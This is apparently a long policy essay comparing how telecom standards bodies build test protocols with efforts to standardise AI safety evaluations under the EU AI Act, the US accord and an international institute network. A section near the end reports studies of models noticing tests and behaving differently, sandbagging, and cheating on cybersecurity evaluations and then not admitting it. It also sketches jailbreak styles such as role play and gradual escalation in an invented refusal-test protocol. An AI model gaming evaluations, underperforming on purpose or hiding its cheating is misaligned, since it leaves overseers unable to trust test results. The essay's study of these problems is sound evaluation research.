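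Only the testing programme produces anything close to a reference result, and it is a service that NIST runs, not a standard that members agreed on. Other laboratories cannot repeat the test because NIST does not release the data. None of these documents sets a pass mark.

It makes sense to leave pass marks out of a general standard, because an error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender could be lethal in a surgical robot. Committees for particular industries are better placed to decide how many errors are too many. They can build on what SC 42 calls its horizontal standards, and SC 42 already shares working groups with the committees for health informatics and financial services. ISO/IEC also requires every provision to be verifiable, which discourages its members from writing numbers for qualities that nobody can yet measure reliably.

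These reasons are less convincing for test methods, especially in Part 8, which covers one kind of system and whose backers want comparable results. Members could require every tester to report the number of prompts, how they chose them and the margin of error, without deciding what score is good enough. They could also specify a small public set of prompts and publish the scores of a few freely available models on it. Laboratories could then check their set-ups against those scores.

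## Is the process fast enough, and who decides and checks?

SC 42 could add shared prompts and reference scores to Part 8, but its members would first have to agree on them, and AI developers would keep releasing new models in the meantime. The companies that know most about testing these models also make the products that the standard would be used to test.

### Years for a standard, months for a model

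The table shows the time from the start of each project, or the earliest date on record, to a text that people outside the group could use.

| Text | Start | Usable text | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP's AI study report | January 2022 | January 2024 | 24 months |
| 3GPP's phone test for CSI prediction | January 2022, with the same study | February 2026, when RAN4 set γ | 49 months |
| ISO/IEC 42119, Part 3 | October 2024 at the latest | Still a draft in August 2026 | At least 22 months so far |
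| EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act | 2023 | October 2026 | At least 34 months |

3GPP opened its record for the study report on 7 January 2022 and placed the approved text under change control on 21 December 2023. The phone test took another two years, not counting the change request needed to make γ binding. The total time for Part 3 is longer than the table shows, because the project already existed when SC 42 numbered it Part 3.

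AI developers work on a shorter schedule. Anthropic released new top models in February, May, August and November 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 eight months later, in November. According to a headline carried with The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, Gemini 4 was close to release the following autumn. In the 24 months that 3GPP spent on its study report, a developer releasing a model every three months would release eight, and one releasing every eight months would release three.

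Testers don't need a new method for every model, though. SGCS and the comparison with the codebook still work for networks that companies designed years after RAN1 chose them, because radio waves behave as they did in 2022 and the task has stayed the same. With general-purpose AI, the task changes as well as the model. A committee that started work in 2023 on tests for chatbots that answer questions might finish after the same products could also browse websites and spend money.

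Some parts of a standard should stay useful longer than others. Rules for drawing a sample of tasks, choosing its size and reporting the margin of error could work for several generations of models, but a fixed list of questions would become outdated much sooner, especially if developers trained on it.

Members also don't have to wait for the final text. Companies in RAN1 ran simulations with provisional settings throughout the study, and outsiders could read the drafts. A delay does more harm when a law depends on the finished document, as happened in Europe.

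### The European deadline that moved

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. It states these requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. In June 2021 two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act.

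The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas the standards should cover: risk management, data quality, record keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. A standard on accuracy or robustness comes closest to an evaluation protocol. Most of the others mainly concern how a company organises its work.

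A draft goes through four steps before it has legal effect:

1. The Commission sends a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover.
2. Experts, who join through their national standards bodies, write the draft. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not take part in drafting.
3. National bodies and the public comment on the draft at an enquiry. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote afterwards.
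4. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

Listing a standard creates a "presumption of conformity". If a company follows the standard, an authority that thinks the company's system breaks the law has to prove it. Without a listed standard, the company has to show that it meets requirements written in general terms.

The standards were due in August 2025. By April, CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026 (Euronews, 2025), and the Commission was prepared to consider temporary guidance to fill the gap. Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. He also notes that existing international standards did not cover some of the Act's requirements. The Commission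 gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems. Its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

Consensus was therefore only one cause of the delay. The Commission does not need agreement among dozens of national bodies, but IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that it also missed the deadline for its own guidance.

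In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, with the aim of having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two shortcuts:

- **A small drafting group.** Experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments".
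- **No second vote.** If the enquiry went well, the standard would skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

The second shortcut matters more for a test method. Suppose a university laboratory finds during the enquiry that a robustness test is easy to cheat. If enough national bodies still approve the draft, the flawed test goes into the published standard and is not corrected until the next version. Until then, companies that pass the test will benefit from the presumption of conformity, unless the Commission catches the flaw in its own review.

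CEN-CENELEC stresses that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that work on the next version will begin immediately after publication. But according to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The first standard to complete all four steps was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026. That was 14 months after the whole set was due. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company that follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act. That article covers how a provider manages quality, so the listing does not settle how accurate or robust a system must be.

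By then the EU had changed the law. The high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, before most of the standards could be ready. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, set new dates, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out:

| Systems | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Those used in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
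| Those in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment's recitals attribute the later start to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. For the first group of systems, the start was postponed by 16 months, about as long as the standards had been delayed. If the remaining standards arrive at the end of 2026, companies will have 11 months to apply them, close to the year they would have had under the original plan.

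That leaves little room for another delay. CEN-CENELEC expected the enquiry on EN 18286 to open within weeks of the October 2025 decision, so the standard took roughly a year from enquiry to listing. A draft that entered its enquiry in early 2027 and took as long would miss the December deadline. The duties would begin anyway, because lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of linking them to the publication of standards.

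The postponement also exempts some systems from the duties. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while a rival's identical tool launched a month later would have to comply.

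Some companies wanted more time, and IAPP quotes Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, arguing that enforcement should be delayed until guidance and standards were in place. Companies that wanted the duties to start later had little reason to hurry the drafting, though that doesn't show that anyone slowed it on purpose.

The EU began regulating general-purpose models, which include the leading language models, before standards were ready. Their providers have had duties on documentation, copyright and training data since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Commission endorsed a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. The code does not bring a presumption of conformity, but it was available much sooner than the standards. The Act as a whole will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's implementation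 timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### Minimum standards in four months

The United States has tried a much faster approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about the most advanced AI models. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

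Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising compliance. It also contained no dates until 3 December, when the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

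| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor | What the auditor must test, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline will be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | What the minimum is |
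| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the meeting takes place on time |

The companies will therefore have had four months from signing the accord to put minimum standards in place, and 59 days from setting the date. Neither period would be long enough for an ISO/IEC enquiry vote, which takes 12 weeks, and the committee work before it.

The companies themselves appear to be drafting the standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and that the accord doesn't specify a single testing method or a common government-appointed auditor. The White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" and names no other author. The word "internal"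 suggests that each company could write its own. Six companies could then meet the deadline with six different minimums, and outsiders would be no better able to compare the companies than before.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, since the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards need to exist. An early start could help if the auditors advise on the standards, but they would then be judging work they had helped design. The National Law Review compares the arrangement with independent auditing in finance and other regulated industries, but a financial auditor checks accounts against rules that the client did not write.

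The government's task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, is working in parallel. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a risk assessment from the president's council of science advisers. The assessment will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models. If the 120 days run from the adoption of the charter, they end on 12 February, nearly two weeks after the companies' standards are due. The companies may therefore have to set their minimums before the government has decided which risks matter most.

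Three of the signatories also want a permanent organisation. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as modelled on the self-regulator that oversees US brokers and investment firms. According to The Information, the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. A Chinese summary by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives its proposed name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and lists its planned functions:

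- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- accrediting independent auditors.

Accreditation could fix one weakness of the accord, which is that each company can pick any auditor it likes. But the planners had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Some doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

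### Who attends, who leads and who can see

In 3GPP, company employees both do and lead the technical work. In April 2026, Puneet Jain, who chaired its system architecture plenary, was a senior director at Intel, according to Jain and Chen. Wanshi Chen, who chaired the radio plenary from 2021 to 2025, had become Apple's head of cellular standards. Chairs judge whether consensus exists and can declare a working agreement, so they decide when a debate is over. Most of them come from the industry involved, which matters even if they do not favour their employers.

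JTC 21 draws on a wider range of people. CEN-CENELEC says its participants include large and small companies, academics, non-governmental organisations, and groups that EU law recognises as representing consumers, workers and other interests. It calls this the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. But the announcement gives no breakdown by employer, and a list of categories can't show how much influence each one has, because a charity that sends one expert to a few meetings adds a category just as a company with ten full-time engineers does.

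A complaint about JTC 21 concerned, among other things, its mix of experts. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, the complainant met Commission officials in January 2025 to discuss this and the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

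Outsiders have had trouble finding out how far the drafts had progressed. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub writes that this used to require insider access to committee meetings or a search through minutes and draft work programmes. The contributor built a public website that tracks each standard's status and target date. 3GPP also relies on companies, but it is much easier to study because anyone can read which firm proposed what.

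Attendance also costs money. Between November 2025 and May 2026, an engineer who wanted to be able to object to RAN4's decisions on AI had to travel to Dallas, Gothenburg and Dalian. The European Commission says its StandICT programme has subsidised the standards work of more than 900 European experts with over €7 million, or roughly €7,800 each. That would cover several trips, but not an engineer's salary for the months of simulation needed to challenge another company's figures.

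JTC 21's small drafting group may widen this gap. Choosing experts who were already active saved time, since they knew the drafts. It also favoured people whose employers could afford to keep them active.

### Do competitors keep one another honest?

According to Business Standard, the central objection to the present system of safety testing is that developers are the main assessors of their own technology. Letting developers write the standards together does not remove this conflict of interest, and it may also give the first movers an advantage. 李 reports concern that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open-source models who would have little say in its rules. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough.

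The usual reply is that nobody else knows enough. The National Law Review argues that AI developers have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack, and that a government rulebook covering every safeguard could quickly become outdated. RAN4's experience supports the first point, since engineers from phone and chip companies were the ones who noticed a way to cheat on the beam test for phones.

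The same example supports a second reply, that rivals check one another. Qualcomm had a strong incentive to expose a loophole that a competitor might use. Similarly, MediaTek's results gave RAN4 a reason to set γ higher than OPPO and Huawei had proposed.

But rivalry works best as a check when the rivals' interests conflict. Competitors will watch for a test that favours one phone maker's design, but all phone makers gain from a test that is cheap and easy to pass. RAN4's members agreed to leave the accuracy of a phone's self-monitoring unchecked and to base γ on the weakest acceptable result.

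3GPP has a partial safeguard because its members come from both sides of the market. Ericsson and Nokia sell the base stations that have to work with a bad phone's reports, and operators such as China Mobile have to deal with customers whose connections fail. SAFA's three founders, by contrast, all develop advanced models. Each has a reason to object to a test that only its rivals could pass, but all three would have to spend time and money on a demanding test. Competition between them is therefore better evidence that a standard is fair to developers than that it is strict enough for the public.

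### Criteria first, then outside checkers

ITU-R, the radio section of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has a process that separates proposers from checkers. It assesses the technologies that want official recognition as 6G, which it calls IMT-2030. IAFI's *Further Updates to the Working Document Towards Preliminary Draft New Report* (2025) contains a draft of the evaluation guidelines, with changes suggested by IAFI, a member of ITU-R. The process has three main stages:

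1. ITU-R's members agree on minimum requirements, test environments and evaluation methods.
2. Each proposer submits a technical description and a complete evaluation of its own technology.
3. Independent groups evaluate all or part of one or more proposals and report whether they meet the requirements.

The independent groups may use their own simulators. The draft encourages each group to test several proposals with the same simulator and to share methods, software and datasets where possible. Testing several proposals with one simulator addresses a problem that RAN1 never solved, because differences between simulators then cannot explain a gap between the proposals' results.

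The draft also stops proposers from tuning each test separately. One of its main measures is average spectral efficiency, the amount of data that a network delivers for the radio spectrum it uses:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_i R_i^{(j)}}{N\,T\,W\,M}$$

*R* is the number of bits that user *i* receives correctly in simulation run *j*, *N* is the number of runs, *T* is the length of each run, *W* is the bandwidth and *M* is the number of transmission points. If 10 transmission points with 100 MHz of bandwidth deliver 6 gigabits in one second, the result is 6 bits per second per hertz for each point.

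A network can raise this average by serving mainly the users with the strongest signals. A second measure therefore covers the user at the fifth percentile, whose service is worse than that of 95 per cent of users. The draft requires proposers to meet both minimums in the same simulation. Otherwise, they might favour strong users in one simulation and weak users in another, and pass both tests with settings that no real network could use together. Proposers are also asked to report how wide their confidence intervals are, which shows whether a narrow pass might be luck.

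Outside checkers still depend on the proposer for information. They take the proposer's figures for signalling overhead into account, and for some requirements they only inspect statements in the proposal. If a company understated its overhead, every independent group could repeat the mistake. Industry also has some influence over the criteria. IAFI's draft contains a note from Qualcomm, which also supplied one of the editors of 3GPP's AI study. A company can push for criteria that suit the technology it is developing, but once the criteria are final, it cannot change them in response to disappointing results.

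This separation takes years. ITU-R's working group had a draft of the guidelines in October 2024, all of it in square brackets. Jain and Chen expect 3GPP to submit its technology before 2030, as part of Release 21. The editors saved some effort by starting from the 5G guidelines. They could do this because the basic measures of a mobile network change little from one generation to the next.

Under the White House accord, auditors are due before standards, the reverse of ITU-R's order. Changing the dates would be simple, but outside evaluators would still depend on AI developers for access to their models. An ITU-R evaluator can simulate a proposed radio system from a written description. Nobody can reconstruct a large AI model that way, so the developer can decide how much access to give and for how long.

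## Can the same method produce safety evaluation standards for advanced AI?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can or will cause serious harm. The term covers three kinds of test. Capability tests show what a model can do, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Misuse tests show how reliably a model refuses people who want help with something harmful. Conduct tests check for harm that nobody asked for, such as a model using someone else's password to finish a routine job.

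Radio engineers worked under conditions that made agreement easier. Several of these hold for capability tests, but very few for conduct tests.

### Five conditions that helped in radio

| In radio | Capability tests | Misuse tests | Conduct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true answer to score against | Often: an attack on software works or fails | Only after someone defines "harmful" | Rarely |
| Shared channel models | Shared questions and software | Shared attacks, though publishing them helps attackers | Simulated workplaces, which models can often identify |
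| An older method to compare with and fall back on | What people achieve without the model | An earlier model, which may have the same weakness | An earlier model, or no AI agent |
| A commercial need to work together | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| A test subject that does not react | No: models may cheat or underperform | Partly: test attacks can be identical to real ones | No: models may act differently in a test |

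A company that simulates a radio channel knows the channel's exact values, so it can score any reconstruction against them. Some capability tests can be scored almost as exactly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.

Someone must decide which responses are acceptable before a misuse test can be scored. The main score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the same model, is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. A company with stricter policies would give the same responses a lower score. For conduct, the closest thing to a true answer is what a model does in ordinary use. Developers see that through monitors, which can miss misbehaviour, as OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment*.

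Safety evaluators have better shared tools than RAN1 had. RAN1's companies agreed on parameters and then generated their own data, whereas AI laboratories can download identical questions and run them with the same software. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, suggests two software packages for this, Inspect and Moonshot. The model is harder to hold constant. The network warns that two cloud providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Answers also vary even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness.

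An earlier AI model is a worse basis for comparison than the codebook, which was public, fixed and older than the AI methods that companies compared with it. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and that readers generally should not compare scores across system cards. It also built its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to defeat earlier models, so those models score badly. This exaggerates the new model's advantage, as a weak baseline would.

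In principle, people working without the model are a better comparator for capability tests. An uplift study compares a group given access to the AI with a group that uses something else, such as an internet search. These studies take far longer than running a set of questions, and the network leaves them out of its guide.

A base station that detects a failing AI model can fall back to the codebook and still serve the phone. A developer can likewise withdraw a model and offer the previous one, but the previous one may be vulnerable to the same attack. And once other people have downloaded a model with a dangerous capability, no one can withdraw it.

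Commercial pressure to adopt a common standard is also weaker for AI. A phone that cannot work with other companies' base stations is useless, so its maker has to accept some common standard, but an AI developer can sell a model without using anyone else's safety test. The network expects businesses and governments to need good measurements when they decide which AI to adopt, which gives developers a reason to cooperate. But buyers mostly want to know whether the product will work, and the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may have no contract with the developer.

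### Joint tests by government institutes

Nine countries and the European Union have been comparing their methods since November 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They ran three joint exercises in the first nine months:

| Exercise | What members tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | One general-purpose model | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
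| Second, February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Third, July 2025 | AI agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, calls the pilot a proof of concept. The pilot took place just before the network's first meeting in San Francisco. It was meant to begin working out how several countries could test a model together, so the method mattered more than the model's result.

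The second exercise resembled what RAN1 would have called a generalisation test. If a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests mainly on English examples, a request in another language is an unfamiliar condition. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea joined the three leaders, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

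The third joint testing exercise was the most ambitious because it tested agents, which plan actions and use tools to carry them out. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists its three problem areas. Members divided the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The aim was to align the members' approaches, according to *International joint testing exercise*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

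Teams can get different results for many reasons, even with the same model and questions. The network's guide mentions the prompt's wording, the amount of reasoning allowed, the number of attempts and the method of combining them. Many laboratories also use a second AI model to grade the answers, and a different grader can change the score. The network recommends checking these graders against human judgement on a representative sample.

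These exercises moved faster than 3GPP's work. In about eight months, members went from testing one model to testing agents in three problem areas, while RAN1's study took two years. But by the end of its study, RAN1 had a protocol that dozens of companies had used. The institutes first wrote down their points of agreement in 2026, and these were much less specific than RAN1's protocol.

### Eight points of agreement

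In December 2025, members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The network published the results of the discussions in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, none of which fixes a test:

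| Members agreed that evaluators should | Each evaluator still decides |
|---|---|
| Set a clear objective before testing | Which objective |
| Explain methods well enough for others to repeat the test | What to withhold because it could help someone cause harm |
| Match the settings to the purpose, either best performance or ordinary use | How much effort to spend on getting the best performance |
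| Check quality, for example by reading transcripts | How many transcripts to read |
| Describe each evaluation separately | The format of the report |
| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | What counts as a main finding |
| Report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions | How much uncertainty is acceptable |
| Consider other languages and cultures | Which ones |

The network also published five open questions. Members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how what it measures could lead to real harm. They were unsure what to prioritise on a limited budget, what information to share, and how flexible a report template should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but had not agreed on how to do so.

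The institutes had agreed on parts of the reporting and left most of the experiment "for further study", as 3GPP would put it. A day after the network's statement, NIST (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and said that CAISI, the US testing centre, would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. The network's statement is not binding, and the network has no equivalent of a plenary vote that could make it a requirement.

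The July 2026 guide is more precise but narrower, dealing mainly with automated capability tests that use existing questions. The network explicitly left out red teaming, including tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also left out most of what is specific to testing agents, the subject of its third exercise. Members had therefore written common guidance for only one of the three kinds of safety evaluation, capability, which is the one that most resembles radio.

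Within that scope, the guide contains the sort of rule that RAN1 would recognise. Evaluators often try out different prompts and settings to get the best from a model. If they do this on the questions they later report, they inflate the score. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets:

1. an exploratory set of about two to five questions, for a first look at how the model behaves
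2. a tuning set, usually 70 to 80 per cent of the total, for choosing prompts and settings
3. an evaluation set, usually 20 to 30 per cent, which evaluators do not look at until they have finished tuning.

The split makes the result less precise. If a model gets 80 per cent of answers right, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way when all 1,000 questions are in the final test, and about 5.5 points when only 200 are. The network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that a large collection needs a smaller share for tuning.

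### Models that recognise a test

A CSI encoder works the same way in the laboratory as in the field, although its maker can tune it to the published test. A language model may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicions that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated assessment. A year later, an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found much higher rates. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they gave six models a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and compared the results with similar real situations from anonymised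 records of OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

One might expect a model to behave better when it has identified a test. In this study, all six did worse, respecting warnings less often in the test than in real use by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The explanation may lie in what each model took the test to be about:

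| The model's guess about the test | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| It measures respect for warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| It measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model might ignore a genuine warning if it mistakes it for a planted trick. The researchers caution that they could only approximately match test cases with real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

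OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports "more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", as quoted in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, found few cases of misbehaviour in that model. But Apollo concluded that because the model showed so much evaluation awareness, these findings "do not provide substantial evidence" either way about its alignment.

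One of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra has the same weakness. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking problems and planted a second solution in the testing software that the model could reach only by cheating. GPT-6 Astra never tried to cheat, whereas its predecessor tried most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up was contrived and that in at least half the cases GPT-6 Astra wrote about how OpenAI would grade it. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

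Capability tests can also be unreliable because a model can underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's monitors did not catch GPT-6 Astra sandbagging when the company told it to. It is harder to establish whether models sandbag without instructions. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological knowledge showed little change from the previous model. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found some improvements and some regressions. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected that it was being tested and underperformed on purpose. The results could also differ because the teams used different tests, and without a common protocol nobody can tell the two explanations apart.

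Models can also cheat on evaluations, which makes them look more capable than they are. UK AISI tested five leading models in 475 cybersecurity runs each, and all five cheated in some of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and others got around network restrictions or probed the testing software. When asked afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. More capable models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones, so the institute suspects the cause is how developers train them.

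These problems weaken a fixed public protocol more than they weaken testing in general. If a standards body publishes the purpose of a test, developers can train models on the test and models can identify it more easily. In the warnings study, the success rate was 46 per cent overall and 61 per cent among attempts in which the model guessed the purpose. If guessing correctly caused the difference, publication alone could raise scores without changing what models do for users. The first point in the network's consensus is that a test should have a clear and documented objective. Standards bodies may therefore need to write the objective down but delay publishing it.

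A pass mark is especially hard to defend. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on a public test. If the gaps in the OpenAI study applied, it might respect warnings anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent of the time in real use, and the next generation could do worse in real use than on the test. Rankings may be more reliable. OpenAI found that models that did well on the test also tended to do well in real use, so a fixed test could still help a buyer choose between two models released at about the same time.

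For misuse, the model recognizing that it is being tested is probably a smaller problem, because a real attacker can type exactly the same prompt as a tester. The model could still behave differently if the tester's prompts arrive in an unusually orderly series.

### An illustration: a refusal test in 3GPP's style

The following protocol is invented. It applies RAN1's cases to a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests, and it fills two gaps in those cases.

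A hypothetical working group of AI developers, government institutes and independent laboratories knows two common ways to disguise a harmful request. An attacker can use role play, presenting the request as a scene in a story, or start a long conversation innocently and work up to the request.

| Set-up | Attacks in the training data | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Matched test | Role play | New examples of role play |
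| Direct transfer | Role play | Long conversations |
| Mixed training | Both | New examples of each, scored separately |
| Held-out test | Both | A third method and a further language, which the laboratories keep secret |
| Retest after an update | Both, plus examples of the third method | Everything above |

The last two rows are the ones that RAN1's cases lacked.

RAN1's companies could train a fresh network for every row because most of their encoders had only a few million parameters. No developer would train one of the largest language models several times for a refusal test. Instead, the developer would train the model once and declare which attack methods it used in training, and the laboratories would run the rows that match that declaration. OpenAI already does something similar, since half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacking model that it kept out of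 training. But OpenAI controls both the training and the test, while in this protocol the laboratories would choose the held-out attacks.

Every laboratory also tests a comparator, which is one openly available model frozen at a named version. Nobody may use the comparator to write or select prompts, which avoids the bias against older models found in OpenAI's test. The comparator also serves as a shared calibration model, which RAN1 never chose. The laboratories also test both models on harmless requests, because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

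Here is a possible result:

| Measure | New model | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, known attacks | 98% | 80% |
| Harmful requests refused, held-out attacks | 85% | 78% |
| Harmless requests answered | 93% | 95% |

The new model's lead shrinks from 18 points to 7 on the held-out attacks. The frozen model loses only 2 points, so these attacks seem only slightly harder in themselves. Most of the new model's 13-point fall is therefore probably because the attacks are unfamiliar.

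**Working assumption.** The attacker gets ten attempts at each request, and the model passes only if it refuses all ten. OpenAI scores its conversational attacks by a similar rule. The number matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of requests that the model refuses *n* times in a row is:

$$R(n)=(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1 per cent, the model still refuses 99 per cent of requests after one attempt, 90 per cent after ten and 37 per cent after a hundred. A member who thinks ten attempts are too few can let the work continue and bring results for a hundred to the next meeting.

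Whether requests with both legitimate and harmful uses count as harmful is still marked "for further study" (FFS). For example, a request to find flaws in a company's software could come from the company's own security staff or from an attacker. Members could apply each developer's own policy (Option 1) or write a common list (Option 2). The choice affects scores. If 200 of 1,000 test prompts are of this kind, and a model answers all of them but refuses the other 800, its refusal rate is 80 per cent if the 200 count as harmful and 100 per cent if the group leaves them out. Until members agree, the laboratories report these prompts separately.

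The protocol deliberately has no pass mark. Members could probably agree on how to count refusals well before they agreed on how many failures to accept.

### What supporters expect and what doubters fear

Supporters can argue for such a protocol even if it is imperfect, because evaluators do not yet share even a vocabulary. The network notes that it uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, while others call that a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, says a consensus is emerging that current evaluations fall short, across jurisdictions with very different approaches to regulation.

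Better reporting looks like the most achievable improvement. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, argues that decision-makers need enough information to understand an evaluation before they can rely on it. The network's guide recommends that laboratories keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the version, provider, settings and exact code, so that another team could repeat the test or find out why its own result differs. RAN1's companies reported many of their choices, but nobody could rerun their simulations from the spreadsheets.

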